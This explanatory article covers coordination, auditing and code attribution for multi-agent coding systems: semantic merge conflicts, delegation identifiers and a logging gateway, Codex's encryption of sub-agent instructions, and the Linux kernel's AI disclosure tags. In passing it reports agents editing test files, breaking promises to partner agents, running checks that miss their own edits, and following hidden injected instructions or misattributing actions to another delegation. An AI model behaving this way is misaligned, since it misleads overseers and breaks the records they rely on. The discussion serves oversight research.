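Semantic conflicts are much harder to count, because someone has to run the merged code and know what it should do. Xia and colleagues tried this with real pull requests from Django. They found 417 pairs that edited a common file, merged cleanly and could start from the same version of the code. An agent then did each pull request's task without seeing the other, and the researchers merged the results.

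Only 1 of 834 runs showed a conflict once the researchers discarded the agents' edits to test files and used the same tests throughout. The merged code had at first seemed to fail often because some agents had edited the test files, and because the researchers had run each change alone on only its own tests but the merged code on both sets.

They then built tasks that were meant to conflict. They took 12 helper functions from Django and altered each in three ways: they renamed it, made it require another argument, or changed the type of result it returned. Meanwhile, an agent using GPT-5.5 wrote new code that called the original helper. In one task, they renamed `phone2numeric`, which turns letters in a phone number into digits. The agent's code worked until the merge, then failed because it still called the old name. Across all the tasks, the code worked before the merge and failed after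 it in 105 of 108 runs.

The true rate for everyday work could be almost anywhere between 1 in 834 and 105 in 108. The real pull requests had already passed human review, and their authors may have fixed any conflicts along the way. The artificial tasks all contained a breaking change, and the agent had to use the function that changed. Xia and colleagues say that neither result measures how common the problem is. Measuring that would require records of agents working in parallel before anyone reviews or repairs their changes.

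Some of these failures would also count as build conflicts in another language. A Java compiler would report a missing function or argument, but a Python program fails only when it reaches the call. The price changes are harder to detect because every name and argument still matches.

The researchers also tested whether agents avoid conflicts if they can see the finished change before they start. They used only simpler, artificial tasks, in which an agent wrote small functions that called four helpers and another change altered up to four of them. Agents that couldn't see the change failed on every helper that had been renamed or needed a new argument. Agents that saw it had no such failures, and averaged 0.13 failures per run when the type of result a helper returned had changed.

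A message of about 130 tokens (roughly 100 words) describing the finished change worked almost as well. It reduced the average number of failures in the simpler tasks from 2.50 to 0.04. In the Django tasks, it prevented failure in 89 of 108 runs. In some of the other runs, the agent edited the helper itself and caused a textual conflict. The messages were complete and accurate because the researchers generated them from a change they had scripted, whereas real agents would have to describe unfinished work.

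### Separate copies and messages

Each agent usually gets its own branch and copy of the files, so that one agent's half-finished work can't break another's. But this only postpones conflicts until the merge, and meanwhile each agent works with an increasingly outdated version of the code.

Agents can try to make up for this by sending messages. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task gave two agents different features to add to the same code. The features often required changes in the same places, but they were compatible. The researchers had written a combined solution for each task to prove it. The agents worked in separate containers and could message each other at any time. To succeed, their changes had to merge and pass the tests for both features.

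Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well coordinate better.

Messages between agents reduced textual conflicts but did not make success significantly more likely. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, much of it about who would edit which lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But in one case, two agents agreed on exactly where each would edit without discussing which values their code should use, and their changes failed after merging.

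Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plan and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. This is worse when agents work in separate copies, because neither can check the other's branch. They suggest that agents exchange details a partner can verify, such as the exact name and arguments of a new function.

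The message "Prices will now depend on the visitor's currency" might have prevented the checkout failure by leading the cache coder to store the currency as well. A message that only said who was editing which file, such as "I'm editing checkout.py and you're editing pricing.py", would have reassured both coders without preventing the failure.

### Locks and assigned files

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a file until it finishes. This prevents two agents from overwriting each other's work, but one of them has to wait. A parent agent can get a similar effect without the wait by assigning different files to each sub-agent at the start. Neither method would have helped with the price changes, because the coders already worked in different files.

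In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (November 2026), Lyu, Yin and Zhang asked Codex agents to build entire programs, either alone or with sub-agents that shared the same set of files. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. In longer runs, the researchers told the main agent to assign each sub-agent its own files and never to let two sub-agents write to the same file.

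Some programs still broke when an agent changed code that many features relied on. In the longer runs with sub-agents, the researchers identified the cause of 22 breakages, and 15 were of this type. In 14 of those 15, the agent had run its own checks after the edit, but none used an input that the edit affected. In one run, the main agent added a rule to a compiler that made it reject text followed by a line break, which every import line contained. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs.

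These figures don't measure conflicts between agents. The main agent caused some of the breakages by itself, and 15 of the 27 breakages by agents working alone were of the same type. However, 2 of the 30 longer runs with sub-agents ended with a program that wouldn't build, while none of the 38 single-agent runs did.

Another of their experiments shows that assigning files to agents can leave necessary work unassigned. The main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. The resulting interpreter failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed. Of these, 69 failed because two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent had been assigned to provide that access.

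*Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026) proposes that agents write their parts of a program in parallel from a shared contract, which specifies the files, functions and data types and how the parts fit together. If an agent changes a function's arguments without updating the contract, an automatic auditor rejects the change, and the agent must either undo it or propose an amendment. This should prevent many build conflicts, although the method's success rate on the largest test, a game of 15 to 25 files, was only 47%. In the shop, the contract would have to record that a price depends on the currency. If it specified only that `price` takes a product and a visitor and returns a number, the currency coder's change would comply with it.

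### Putting tasks in order

If the cache coder had started after the currency coder finished, it would have found a `price` function that used the visitor's currency. It might still have written an incorrect cache, but it would have had the information it was missing. The reverse order is riskier, because the currency coder would have to notice a cache in a different file.

Scheduling jobs to avoid conflicts makes the work take longer. Subramanian and colleagues simulated different schedules for 19,397 pull requests in 97 repositories. Doing the jobs one at a time prevented any two open pull requests from editing the same file, but the whole set of work took a median of 167.3% longer. A scheduler given a list of the files each job would change could prevent all overlaps with 33.4% more time. A more realistic scheduler, which predicted overlaps from information available when each pull request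 opened, avoided a median of 91.7% of them, and the work took 65.0% longer.

The simulation assumed that an agent's start time would not affect which files it edited, and it counted shared files rather than actual conflicts. A scheduler of this type would probably have let the two price changes run at the same time. OpenAI advises using a single agent when each step depends on the one before. This keeps that part of the work in strict order, but someone has to recognise the dependency first.

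### Documents that merge automatically

Agents can also edit one shared document at the same time, as people do in an online word processor. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes a system that does this using a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a way of storing data so that every copy ends up the same once it has received the same edits, in any order. If two agents insert text at the same place, the system keeps both insertions in a fixed order, whereas Git would stop the merge until someone resolved the conflict.

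In Pugachev's design, one agent writes an outline with a list of unfinished parts, and up to five others fill them in. To claim a part, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If two agents have claimed the same part, the system keeps one name, and the other agent looks for other work. These claims work much like locks on tasks, although Pugachev calls the system lock-free because agents can edit the text without waiting for each other.

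The test consisted of 600 runs on six small web programs, half with agents working in parallel and half in sequence. No run had a merge failure. Working in parallel was 21.1% faster on one program and 39.4% slower on another, partly because parallel agents often wrote far more code.

The system accepts every combination of edits, so the absence of merge failures doesn't show that the edits were compatible. It would accept two functions with the same name, or a stored price with no currency. After checking 60 runs by hand, Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of runs had semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types. That would be only three to six of the runs checked. The same passage gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, without explaining them. They can't be conflict rates if the overall rate is 5–10%, but they might be each group's share of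 the conflicts found. Until someone checks more runs, the safest conclusion is that semantic conflicts occurred at an unknown rate.

### Conflicting instructions

Instructions can conflict, just as code can. The planning agent asked one coder to cache prices and another to show prices in each visitor's currency. These requests are compatible only if the cache also records the currency, and neither coder was told to do that. The planning agent had both assignments in its context, so it was in the best position to spot the connection.

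Agents can also receive nearly the same job twice. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with almost identical titles, and 79.6% of the pairs had no changed file in common. Some of these may have been separate parts of a larger job. But if two agents each try to speed up a shop's checkout, one might add a cache in checkout.py and the other in pricing.py. Git would merge both, and the shop would have to keep two sets of stored prices up to date.

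Other instructions contradict each other outright. Suppose an issue in the shop's project contains the instruction "Keep the price cache off until someone has tested it with dollars," while the instruction file still contains the line "Turn on any finished feature that is still off." Git never compares them, because the issue isn't part of the code. Even if both were in the same file, a few lines apart, they would merge cleanly. A compiler doesn't check English, and a test can confirm that the switch works but not whether anyone wants it on.

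The deployment agent reads the instruction file and turns the cache on. A maintenance agent reads the issue and turns the cache off. If both agents have permission to change the setting, the settings service accepts both requests, and the later one takes effect. The next time the deployment agent looks for finished features that are off, it will find the cache and turn it on again.

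## Linking each action to the delegation behind it

The shop needs to find out which request led the deployment agent to turn on the price cache. Suppose the user had a second task running that night. Besides asking for a faster checkout, the user had told the planning agent to get the shop ready for a sale, and the planning agent had passed parts of both tasks to the same deployment agent. That agent uses one service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. The settings service's log looks like this:

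| Time | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00:05 | deploy-bot | Read the list of finished features |
| 00:00:09 | deploy-bot | Turned on the sale banner |
| 00:00:14 | deploy-bot | Turned on the price cache |
| 00:00:21 | deploy-bot | Restarted the checkout |

The banner clearly belongs to the sale. The cache looks like part of the checkout task, though an agent preparing for the sale might also cache prices to handle the extra visitors. The other two actions would suit either task.

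Delegation membership links an action to the delegation under which an agent performed it. If the agent turned on the cache for the sale, the shop should examine what the planning agent asked for in that task. To later reverse everything the agent did for the sale, the shop needs a complete list of those actions.

The account name doesn't link an action to the delegation behind it, because it only shows whose credential the settings service accepted. Even a token that names the user and both agents would contain the same names for both tasks.

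Programs can record causal order, or which step triggered which, in a trace that gives each step an ID and a link to the step that triggered it. For example, turning on the cache might trigger the restart. But traces and delegations don't always match one to one. One delegation can produce several unconnected traces, as when an agent fails and starts again an hour later. A trace can also contain actions under several delegations, because a request from the planning agent may trigger work that the deployment agent does under its own, narrower delegation.

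### Several answers that fit the same log

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that audit logs and traces are not enough, in general, to recover delegation membership. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for searching logs. They give an example in which one agent works under two delegations, d₁ and d₂, at the same time and produces six events:

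| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read a file in Drive | A |
| e₂ | Read messages in Slack | B |
| e₃ | Read a file in Drive | A |
| e₄ | Read a page in Confluence | B |
| e₅ | Post a message in Slack | B |
| e₆ | Write a file in Drive | A |

The paper proposes two ways to divide the events. The first assigns everything in trace A to d₁, while the second assigns everything in Drive to d₁. The paper presents these as incompatible, but as printed they are the same, since both assign events e₁, e₃ and e₆ to d₁.

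The example is easy to repair by moving e₃ to trace B. Dividing by trace would then give d₁ only e₁ and e₆, while dividing by tool would still give it all three Drive events. Alternatively, the table can stay as it is, since it also allows a division with the four reads under d₁ and the post and the write under d₂.

Another of their examples, which needs no correction, has five events in Docs and Slack, all within a short time and each in its own trace. Grouping them by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five.

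The general result can be stated with a few symbols. Let E be the set of logged events, R_causal the links that show which event triggered which, and attr the other logged fields, such as the account, the action and the time. Let D be the set of delegations. Membership is a relation R_auth ⊆ D × E, which contains the pair (d, e) if event e happened under delegation d. Mishra and Sharad treat logging as a function that leaves out the last two items:

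F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

They prove that two different membership relations can produce exactly the same log. They take any log with at least two events, assume two delegations, and divide the events between them in two different ways. F does not depend on the division, so its output is the same both times, and nobody can work out the right division from it.

There are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n events between two delegations if each has at least one event. That makes 62 for the six events above and 14 for the shop's four log entries.

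### How much the proposition proves

Mishra and Sharad assume that the logged fields don't encode membership, and their conclusion that membership can't be recovered from those fields follows almost directly. If the settings service had logged a reliable task number with each action, the proposition wouldn't apply. It therefore can't show that a particular company's logs are inadequate, and someone has to check which fields they contain.

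The proof also allows every possible division, however implausible. In the shop, the banner must belong to the sale, which reduces the 14 divisions to 7. If the checkout delegation permitted only the cache switch, it couldn't have covered the restart, which would leave even fewer. Times and feature names might then make one division much more likely than the others, so an investigator can often make a good guess even when the log doesn't prove which division is correct.

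The proposition is more useful as a warning about what to collect. Even if the shop recorded times to the millisecond and traced every step, its records would not rule out any division unless some field depended on the delegation. An investigator who needs certainty therefore needs a field of that kind.

### Why a session number isn't enough

Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why logging a session or task number with each action fails to link the action to the delegation behind it. Sub-agents that run in different systems open separate sessions, so the checkout task could have one number at the planning agent's company and another at the deployment agent's. An agent that retries a job may also get a new number each time. Finally, a plain number doesn't show which session delegated the work, so if the planning agent passes on part of a task, nothing connects the new session to the old one.

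A session can also cover too much. If the deployment agent runs all night and receives both tasks in one session, all four log entries have the same session number.

These objections concern the way systems usually issue session numbers. A number would work if a trusted system issued it once for each delegation, every agent passed it on, and each new number were linked to the one above it. Mishra and Sharad propose something close to this, with added rules about who may issue the identifiers and how to describe actions. They argue that without such rules, a field called "delegation_id" is only text that any program can fill in.

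### Four requirements and a gateway

A system is called delegation-observable if an investigator can find every event under a delegation, including events under any further delegations made from it, without guessing from timestamps which events belong to it. This definition leads to four requirements.

| Requirement | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Each event has a lasting delegation identifier | The entry for the cache identifies the checkout task or the sale task |
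| The record keeps delegations separate from traces | A restart an hour later has a new trace but the same delegation identifier |
| Each delegation has a link to the one it came from | A search for the checkout task also finds the work of the cache coder and the deployment agent |
| All tools use common terms for actions and resources | Editing a file and changing a setting both appear as "write" |

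By their assessment, ordinary audit logs only partly meet the last requirement and meet none of the others. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for traces, can carry a delegation identifier but doesn't define what the identifier means or how one delegation leads to another.

The links between delegations form a lineage. To find everything that happened under delegation d, an investigator collects the events of d and of all its descendants:

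{ e : (d′, e) ∈ R_auth, where d′ = d or d′ is a descendant of d }

The identifiers have to enter the record when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably add them later. Mishra and Sharad assign this job to a gateway, a piece of software between the agents and their tools. It intercepts each tool call, creates or checks the delegation identifier, and links it to a principal whose identity the system has verified. It then translates the tool's own name for the operation into a standard verb, such as read, write, share or invoke, and writes a record. In the shop, the record for the cache might look like this:

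```
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T00:00:14Z",
  "event_id": "event-3",
  "delegation_id": "cache-switch-01",
  "delegation_parent_id": "faster-checkout-01",
  "principal": { "user_id": "shop-user-17" },
  "agent": { "agent_id": "deployment-agent" },
  "tool": { "name": "shop-settings" },
  "action": { "semantic": "write", "outcome": "success" },
  "resource": { "id": "price-cache" }
}
```

The shop can answer its question from the third and fourth lines, which show that the agent switched on the cache under a delegation from the checkout task, not because of the sale.

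If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records it as unbound or unknown. An investigator can then tell an action outside any known delegation from a gap in the log. The distinction would matter if the deployment agent had turned on the cache only because its company's contract covers all finished features.

The gateway treats what it observes as authoritative and anything the agent adds as a hint. Otherwise, a faulty or hostile agent could attribute its actions to someone else's delegation. However, if the deployment agent has two tasks in the same context, the gateway can see its request to turn on the cache but cannot tell which task the request is for. Only the agent can supply that information, and the gateway cannot check it independently. The shop could avoid the problem by starting a separate run of the deployment agent for each task, with its own connection to the gateway.

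Some actions may also serve both tasks. For example, the checkout might need a single restart for both the cache and the sale. The relation R_auth allows an event to belong to two delegations, but the record has space for only one identifier.

### What the tests measured

Mishra and Sharad tested how well an investigator could group events without delegation identifiers. Most of their data came from a simulation of 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three workflows. Only 60–80% of the simulated events had a trace ID.

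Grouping events by trace worked poorly in two of the workflows. It recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when agents repeatedly failed and retried. A single delegation's events were typically split into 35 unconnected pieces in the parallel workflow and 55 in the retry workflow.

In the workflow where several agents worked together, however, each delegation produced one connected trace, and grouping events by trace recovered all of a delegation's events in the median case. Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of their set-up, but a company could arrange it deliberately by giving each delegation exactly one trace, shared with no other delegation. The trace ID would then show which delegation an event belongs to, and the proposition would no longer apply.

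In every workflow, grouping events by time recovered all of a delegation's events in the median case. But the measure doesn't penalise groups that are too large, so putting the whole night's log into one group would also get a perfect score. The researchers don't report how many unrelated events the groups contained.

Their other main figure, ambiguity, is harder to interpret. They define it as the number of groupings that fit the data, and the largest value they report is 107,718. But by the reasoning behind their proposition, just 20 events under two delegations could be divided in more than a million ways, and their simulated delegations had 20 to 500 events each. The reported values must count something narrower. The text and the results table also differ on whether a value of 10,856 came from grouping by trace or by time.

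The gateway approach gets a perfect score by design for every event that passes through the gateway, since the gateway's own records also served as the correct answers. The test on real tool calls, with about 70,000 events, measured the overhead. The average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the extra delay was under 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead in large deployments.

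They also estimate that typical questions would take an analyst 1 to 3 steps with the identifiers, compared with 6 to 14 without them. This seems plausible, but they counted the steps in their own example queries and didn't time any analysts.

This works only if agents reach their tools through the gateway. If the deployment agent can also call the settings service directly, the gateway has no record of that call. The shop might notice the gap if it expected activity there, but it couldn't tell what the agent had done. A person can also hide a pattern by splitting it across several delegations. To leak ten documents, they could create ten delegations that each read one document, and an eleventh that shares them. No single delegation would look unusual, so an investigator would have to search by user to find the pattern.

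### Actions without intentions

The records cover what agents do under a delegation, but Mishra and Sharad state that the records don't cover intentions. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document and an agent follows it, the gateway records the resulting actions under whichever delegation was active.

The same would happen with the line in the shop's instruction file. If the deployment agent read "Turn on any finished feature that is still off" while working on the sale, the record would place the cache under the sale task. That would correctly identify the delegation the agent was using, but nobody who asked for the sale had wanted a cache.

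The records can still show that a task has grown beyond the user's request. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a summary of the quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches customer records, then reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large chat channel. If all four steps carried the same identifier, software could flag the new type of data and the first time the agent shared anything. A person would still have to decide whether the agent had made a mistake, followed a hidden instruction or had a legitimate reason.

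### Encrypted instructions in Codex

Conversely, a log can link an action to a delegation but leave the instruction unreadable, as happened in OpenAI's Codex in 2026. Codex keeps a log of each session on the user's computer. This log used to include the instructions that a parent agent gave its sub-agents. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) gives the example "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." After OpenAI merged a change on 5 June, the log contained encrypted text instead of these instructions.

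The change applies to the second version of Codex's multi-agent system and works in four steps:

1. The parent agent's model, which runs on OpenAI's servers, writes an instruction for a sub-agent.
2. OpenAI's service encrypts the instruction and sends it to the Codex program on the user's computer.
3. Codex stores the encrypted text and sends it back to the service when it starts the sub-agent.
4. The service decrypts the instruction and gives it to the sub-agent's model.

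The encryption covers first assignments, follow-up tasks and other messages between agents. OpenAI can read all of them, but the user can't. The user can still see the commands the sub-agent ran, what they returned, the code it changed and its final report.

The Decoder's news article *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that developers using GPT-5.5 couldn't turn off the encryption until OpenAI apparently moved that model back to readable messages. The larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, required encryption, while the smallest, Luna, did not. Several developers also complained that sub-agents sometimes failed to start work because the service couldn't decrypt their instructions.

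On 13 June, the GitHub user ignatremizov objected in *Regression* that the change had removed the readable record of tasks. According to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026), he is Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat. The main complaint is that faults are harder to trace without this record. If a sub-agent breaks a project's tests, the developer needs to know whether the parent agent told it to update the tests or to rewrite them all. The first instruction would suggest that the sub-agent made the mistake, and the second that the parent did.

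The planning agent's work in the shop would raise the same question. The log would show that it had created the cache coder, along with the code that files each price under its product number. But nobody at the shop could tell from the log whether the planning agent had asked for prices to be filed that way or had only asked for a cache and left the details to the coder.

Before June, Codex already hid the model's reasoning from users by encrypting it, along with the shortened versions of long conversations that it keeps to save space. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that hiding an instruction is more serious, because reasoning contributes to a model's own answer while an instruction sets another agent to work. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since reasoning can also lead directly to a command. But when only the reasoning is hidden, a developer can still compare the command with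 the request the model received. For a sub-agent, that request is now encrypted.

Mishra and Sharad's gateway wouldn't fill this gap, because it deliberately records no prompts or message contents. It could show that the cache coder's edits belonged to a particular delegation, but not what the planning agent had asked for.

### The proposed readable copy

Remizov proposed that Codex keep sending the encrypted instruction to the sub-agent but store a readable copy on the user's computer. He also published a modified version of Codex that lets users choose between encrypted messages, encrypted messages with a readable copy of up to 8 KiB, and readable messages throughout. On 27 July, the issue was still open and OpenAI hadn't officially replied.

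The Codex program on the user's computer couldn't check a readable copy against the original, because it can't decrypt the original. The user would have to trust whatever produced the copy, whether OpenAI's service or the parent agent's model.

The other workarounds are weaker. Developers can use Luna, which is less capable than Sol and Terra. They can tell the parent agent to write each assignment to a file before delegating it, but the agent may skip this step or write something different from what it sends. They can also have Codex log every delegation automatically, but the log captures only the encrypted text. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, an article on a French site for developers, reports that some developers have stopped using sub-agents.

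OpenAI had given no reason for the change when The Decoder reported on it. Some developers suspect that the company wants to stop rivals from training models on the instructions. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) similarly suggests that the instructions reveal OpenAI's methods for dividing up work. The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible reason, because OpenAI already encrypts some intermediate data so that it doesn't have to keep readable text on its servers between requests. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* suggests that the change may also be meant to stop attackers from tricking a sub-agent into revealing its instructions.

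Remizov's proposal to keep a copy on the user's computer is compatible with the first explanation, that OpenAI wants to avoid storing readable text on its servers. It conflicts with the second, that OpenAI wants to keep the instructions from competitors, because a competitor can also be a user. OpenAI hasn't responded to the proposal, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but this is weak evidence because companies leave many issues unanswered.

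In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation of its multi-agent mode still described encrypted messages between agents. This mode is separate from Codex's local log. The documentation's sample data shows the sender, the recipient, the new agent's short task name and the setting for how much of the conversation that agent receives, but the message itself appears only as "enc_...". Developers also can't request a summary of the model's reasoning in this mode.

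Each tool call in this data includes the name of the agent that made it, which usually identifies the delegation. But a sub-agent keeps its name when it gets a second job. The developer would then have to work out which job a call belonged to from the order of entries, without being able to read either assignment.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published four weeks before the June change, explains how the company monitors its own use of Codex. According to OpenAI, ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, and security staff have to work out why. Codex could help because it can export users' prompts, decisions to approve or refuse an action, the results of tool calls and decisions about network access. When a security alert involves Codex, an AI agent at OpenAI examines the original request and these records, then passes its analysis to the security team.

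OpenAI's list didn't include instructions from one agent to another, so the June change didn't break an explicit promise. The user's prompt is also still available, and it may well explain a strange command from a single agent. But when the command comes from a sub-agent several delegations down, the user's prompt might be only "speed up the checkout", while the instruction that led to the command is encrypted.

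## Tracing lines of code to the agent that wrote them

One line in checkout.py, `stored[product] = price(product, visitor)`, stores a price without its currency, so the shop undercharges visitors who pay in dollars. A delegation identifier on the change would show which task the change belonged to, but not who wrote that line.

The author of a line of code is the agent or person that wrote it. For example, a planning agent might ask for a cache, a coding agent might write it, and a reviewing agent might approve it. Any of several parties, including the user, could commit the code, so a record of who committed or approved a line doesn't establish who wrote it.

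### What Git stores

Suppose the cache coder works on the user's computer and commits its change there. Git might display the commit like this:

```
commit 7d3e0a1
Author:     Shop User 17 <user17@shop.example>
AuthorDate: Tue Oct 6 14:20:00 2026 +0000
Commit:     Shop User 17 <user17@shop.example>
CommitDate: Tue Oct 6 14:20:00 2026 +0000

    Add a price cache to the checkout

    Co-authored-by: Cache Coder <cache-coder@agents.example>
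```

The author field is meant to name whoever wrote the change, and the "Commit" field is meant to name whoever saved it in the repository. The two names differ when, for example, a project's maintainer adds a change that a contributor sent by email. Git normally takes both names from settings on the computer and doesn't check them, so an agent that uses the user's settings appears as the user in both fields.

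The last line is a trailer, an optional label and value at the end of a commit message. Without it, nothing in this commit would show that an agent was involved. Some coding agents add a trailer automatically, but it is ordinary text, so the user can delete it and any program can write one with any name. The trailer also applies to the whole commit, so it would look the same if the user had written half of the code by hand.

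Agents can instead commit under their own GitHub accounts, often called bot accounts. This keeps the user's name out of the author field, but if the account belongs to a product, two sub-agents of that product will still share it.

### The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Its contributors email changes, called patches, to maintainers. The kernel developer Sasha Levin first disclosed his use of a large language model (LLM) with the trailer "Co-developed-by". LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that another developer suggested a new tag, such as "Assisted-by".

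The kernel adopted that tag. In the version for Linux 7.0, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* gave this format:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The last two items were optional and identified specialised programs for analysing code. The same document allows only humans to add another trailer, "Signed-off-by". Contributors use it to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

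In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a simpler format by Christian Brauner that replaced the names of the agent and model with "LLM". Brauner argued that the names gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little useful information. In a message that Chehab (2026) quotes, Theodore Ts'o also objected to requiring a model's name because some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. By September, the format in the Linux kernel documentation was just "Assisted-by: LLM".

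In the shop, this tag would be the same on the cache coder's commit and the currency coder's commit. The older format might not have distinguished them either, since all the agents in a run of OpenAI's multi-agent mode use the same model.

On 8 October, the Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of about 30 kernel developers, agreed to drop the tag. Few people were using it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count that 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the Linux 7.3 cycle carried the tag. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. These figures suggest that a missing tag was very weak evidence that a human had written the code, though they don't give a compliance rate, because someone who uses an LLM may not use it for every patch.

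By early November, the tag had disappeared from the Linux kernel documentation. The ban on agents adding "Signed-off-by" was still there.

### The argument over disclosure

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, defended the tag in July. He wrote that he didn't care about the model's name and only wanted a "signal" that someone had used an LLM, to guide his review (quoted in Layton, 2026). By October he supported removing the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

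Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, still wanted some form of required disclosure. He argued that a rule tells contributors what the project expects, even if some of them ignore it. The kernel has always had contributors who break its rules, and maintainers reject their work.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that contributors must understand their code and that their choice of tools has little to do with it. He suggested sarcastically that, by Pinchart's reasoning, the kernel should also forbid compilers. The comparison is unfair to Pinchart, who had asked for disclosure, not a ban. It also overlooks that a compiler translates what a programmer has already written, whereas an LLM can add something the programmer never considered. Torvalds had made a better argument in January, when he pointed out that people who send careless AI-generated patches don't label them.

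Nobody can force contributors to disclose that they used an LLM, either. According to a reply on the kernel mailing list, people can deny it, and maintainers have no definite proof. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer, before applying patches, removed tags that honest contributors had added.

Some developers thought it more useful to record what the LLM had done. Pinchart suggested "Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases" (quoted in Stoakes, 2026), and Konstantin Ryabitsev taught an agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Such notes would tell a reviewer much more, though contributors would still have to decide how much help is worth mentioning. One participant in the discussion asked where the limit lies, contrasting a patch generated from a single prompt with one that an LLM wrote but the contributor carefully reviewed.

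The summit suggested putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, has a similar policy. It requires contributors to disclose their use of AI tools but forbids trailers that credit the tools, according to a message that quotes LWN's report. Both approaches suit reviewers, who need the information before they merge a change, but someone tracing a fault two years later would not find it in the Git history and would have to find the original email or pull request.

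LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that without the tag, nobody can readily tell whether LLM-generated code caused a defect. But only 10% of changes had the tag, so this was already true of most of them. LPAR also worries about the kernel's licence, the GPL, which relies on copyright. In the United States, purely AI-generated material has no copyright protection, and applicants who register a mixed work must disclose which parts AI generated. But the tag covered whole patches, so it couldn't have identified the AI-generated parts of a patch.

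Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that other projects have different rules. The operating system NetBSD bans AI-generated code, while the developers of the graphics library Mesa require contributors to understand any generated code they submit. A ban is no easier to enforce than a labelling rule, because maintainers still have to recognise AI-generated code that nobody has declared.

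### Agent Trace

Git's `blame` command gives the last commit that changed each line of a file. For the faulty line in checkout.py, it would give commit 7d3e0a1 and Shop User 17. The consultancy Thoughtworks points out in *Agent Trace* (2026) that `blame` doesn't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* is a specification for recording this line by line. Cursor makes an AI code editor, but the format isn't tied to it. A record for the cache coder's function, with the fields used in Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, might look like this:

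```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "record-51",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T14:20:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "7d3e0a1" },
  "tool": { "name": "example-agent", "version": "2.0" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "checkout.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": ".../session/cache-coder-01",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 12, "end_line": 17 }]
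    }]
  }]
}
```

(A real record would have a long unique number as its "id" and a full address as its "url".) The record attributes lines 12 to 17 to an AI model and links them to the conversation in which the model wrote them. The contributor type can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" means that a human edited AI output or an AI edited human code.

Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, considers the link to the conversation the main improvement. It argues that Git stores only the changed lines because developers in 2005 exchanged patches by email and had to keep them small, but that developers now lack context. In the shop, the conversation could show whether the cache coder had considered currencies. But the record contains only the conversation's address, so the shop can check this only while someone keeps the conversation and lets the shop read it. Even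 then, the most important part may be unreadable if a parent agent's instructions are encrypted, as in some versions of Codex.

None of the fields above identifies the parent agent, the delegation or the principal. The format allows extra "metadata", so a company could record them there. In *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, a user of Cursor's forum proposes keeping the steps of a workflow in a separate record and using Agent Trace only for the code.

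The specification also lets implementers choose how to store the records. One implementation, *agentdiff 0.1.30*, connects to coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and writes its records to the repository. Its developers say that each record includes the agent's name, the model, the exact lines and an excerpt from the prompt. The excerpt could help the shop if the link stopped working.

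### Reformatted, squashed and copied code

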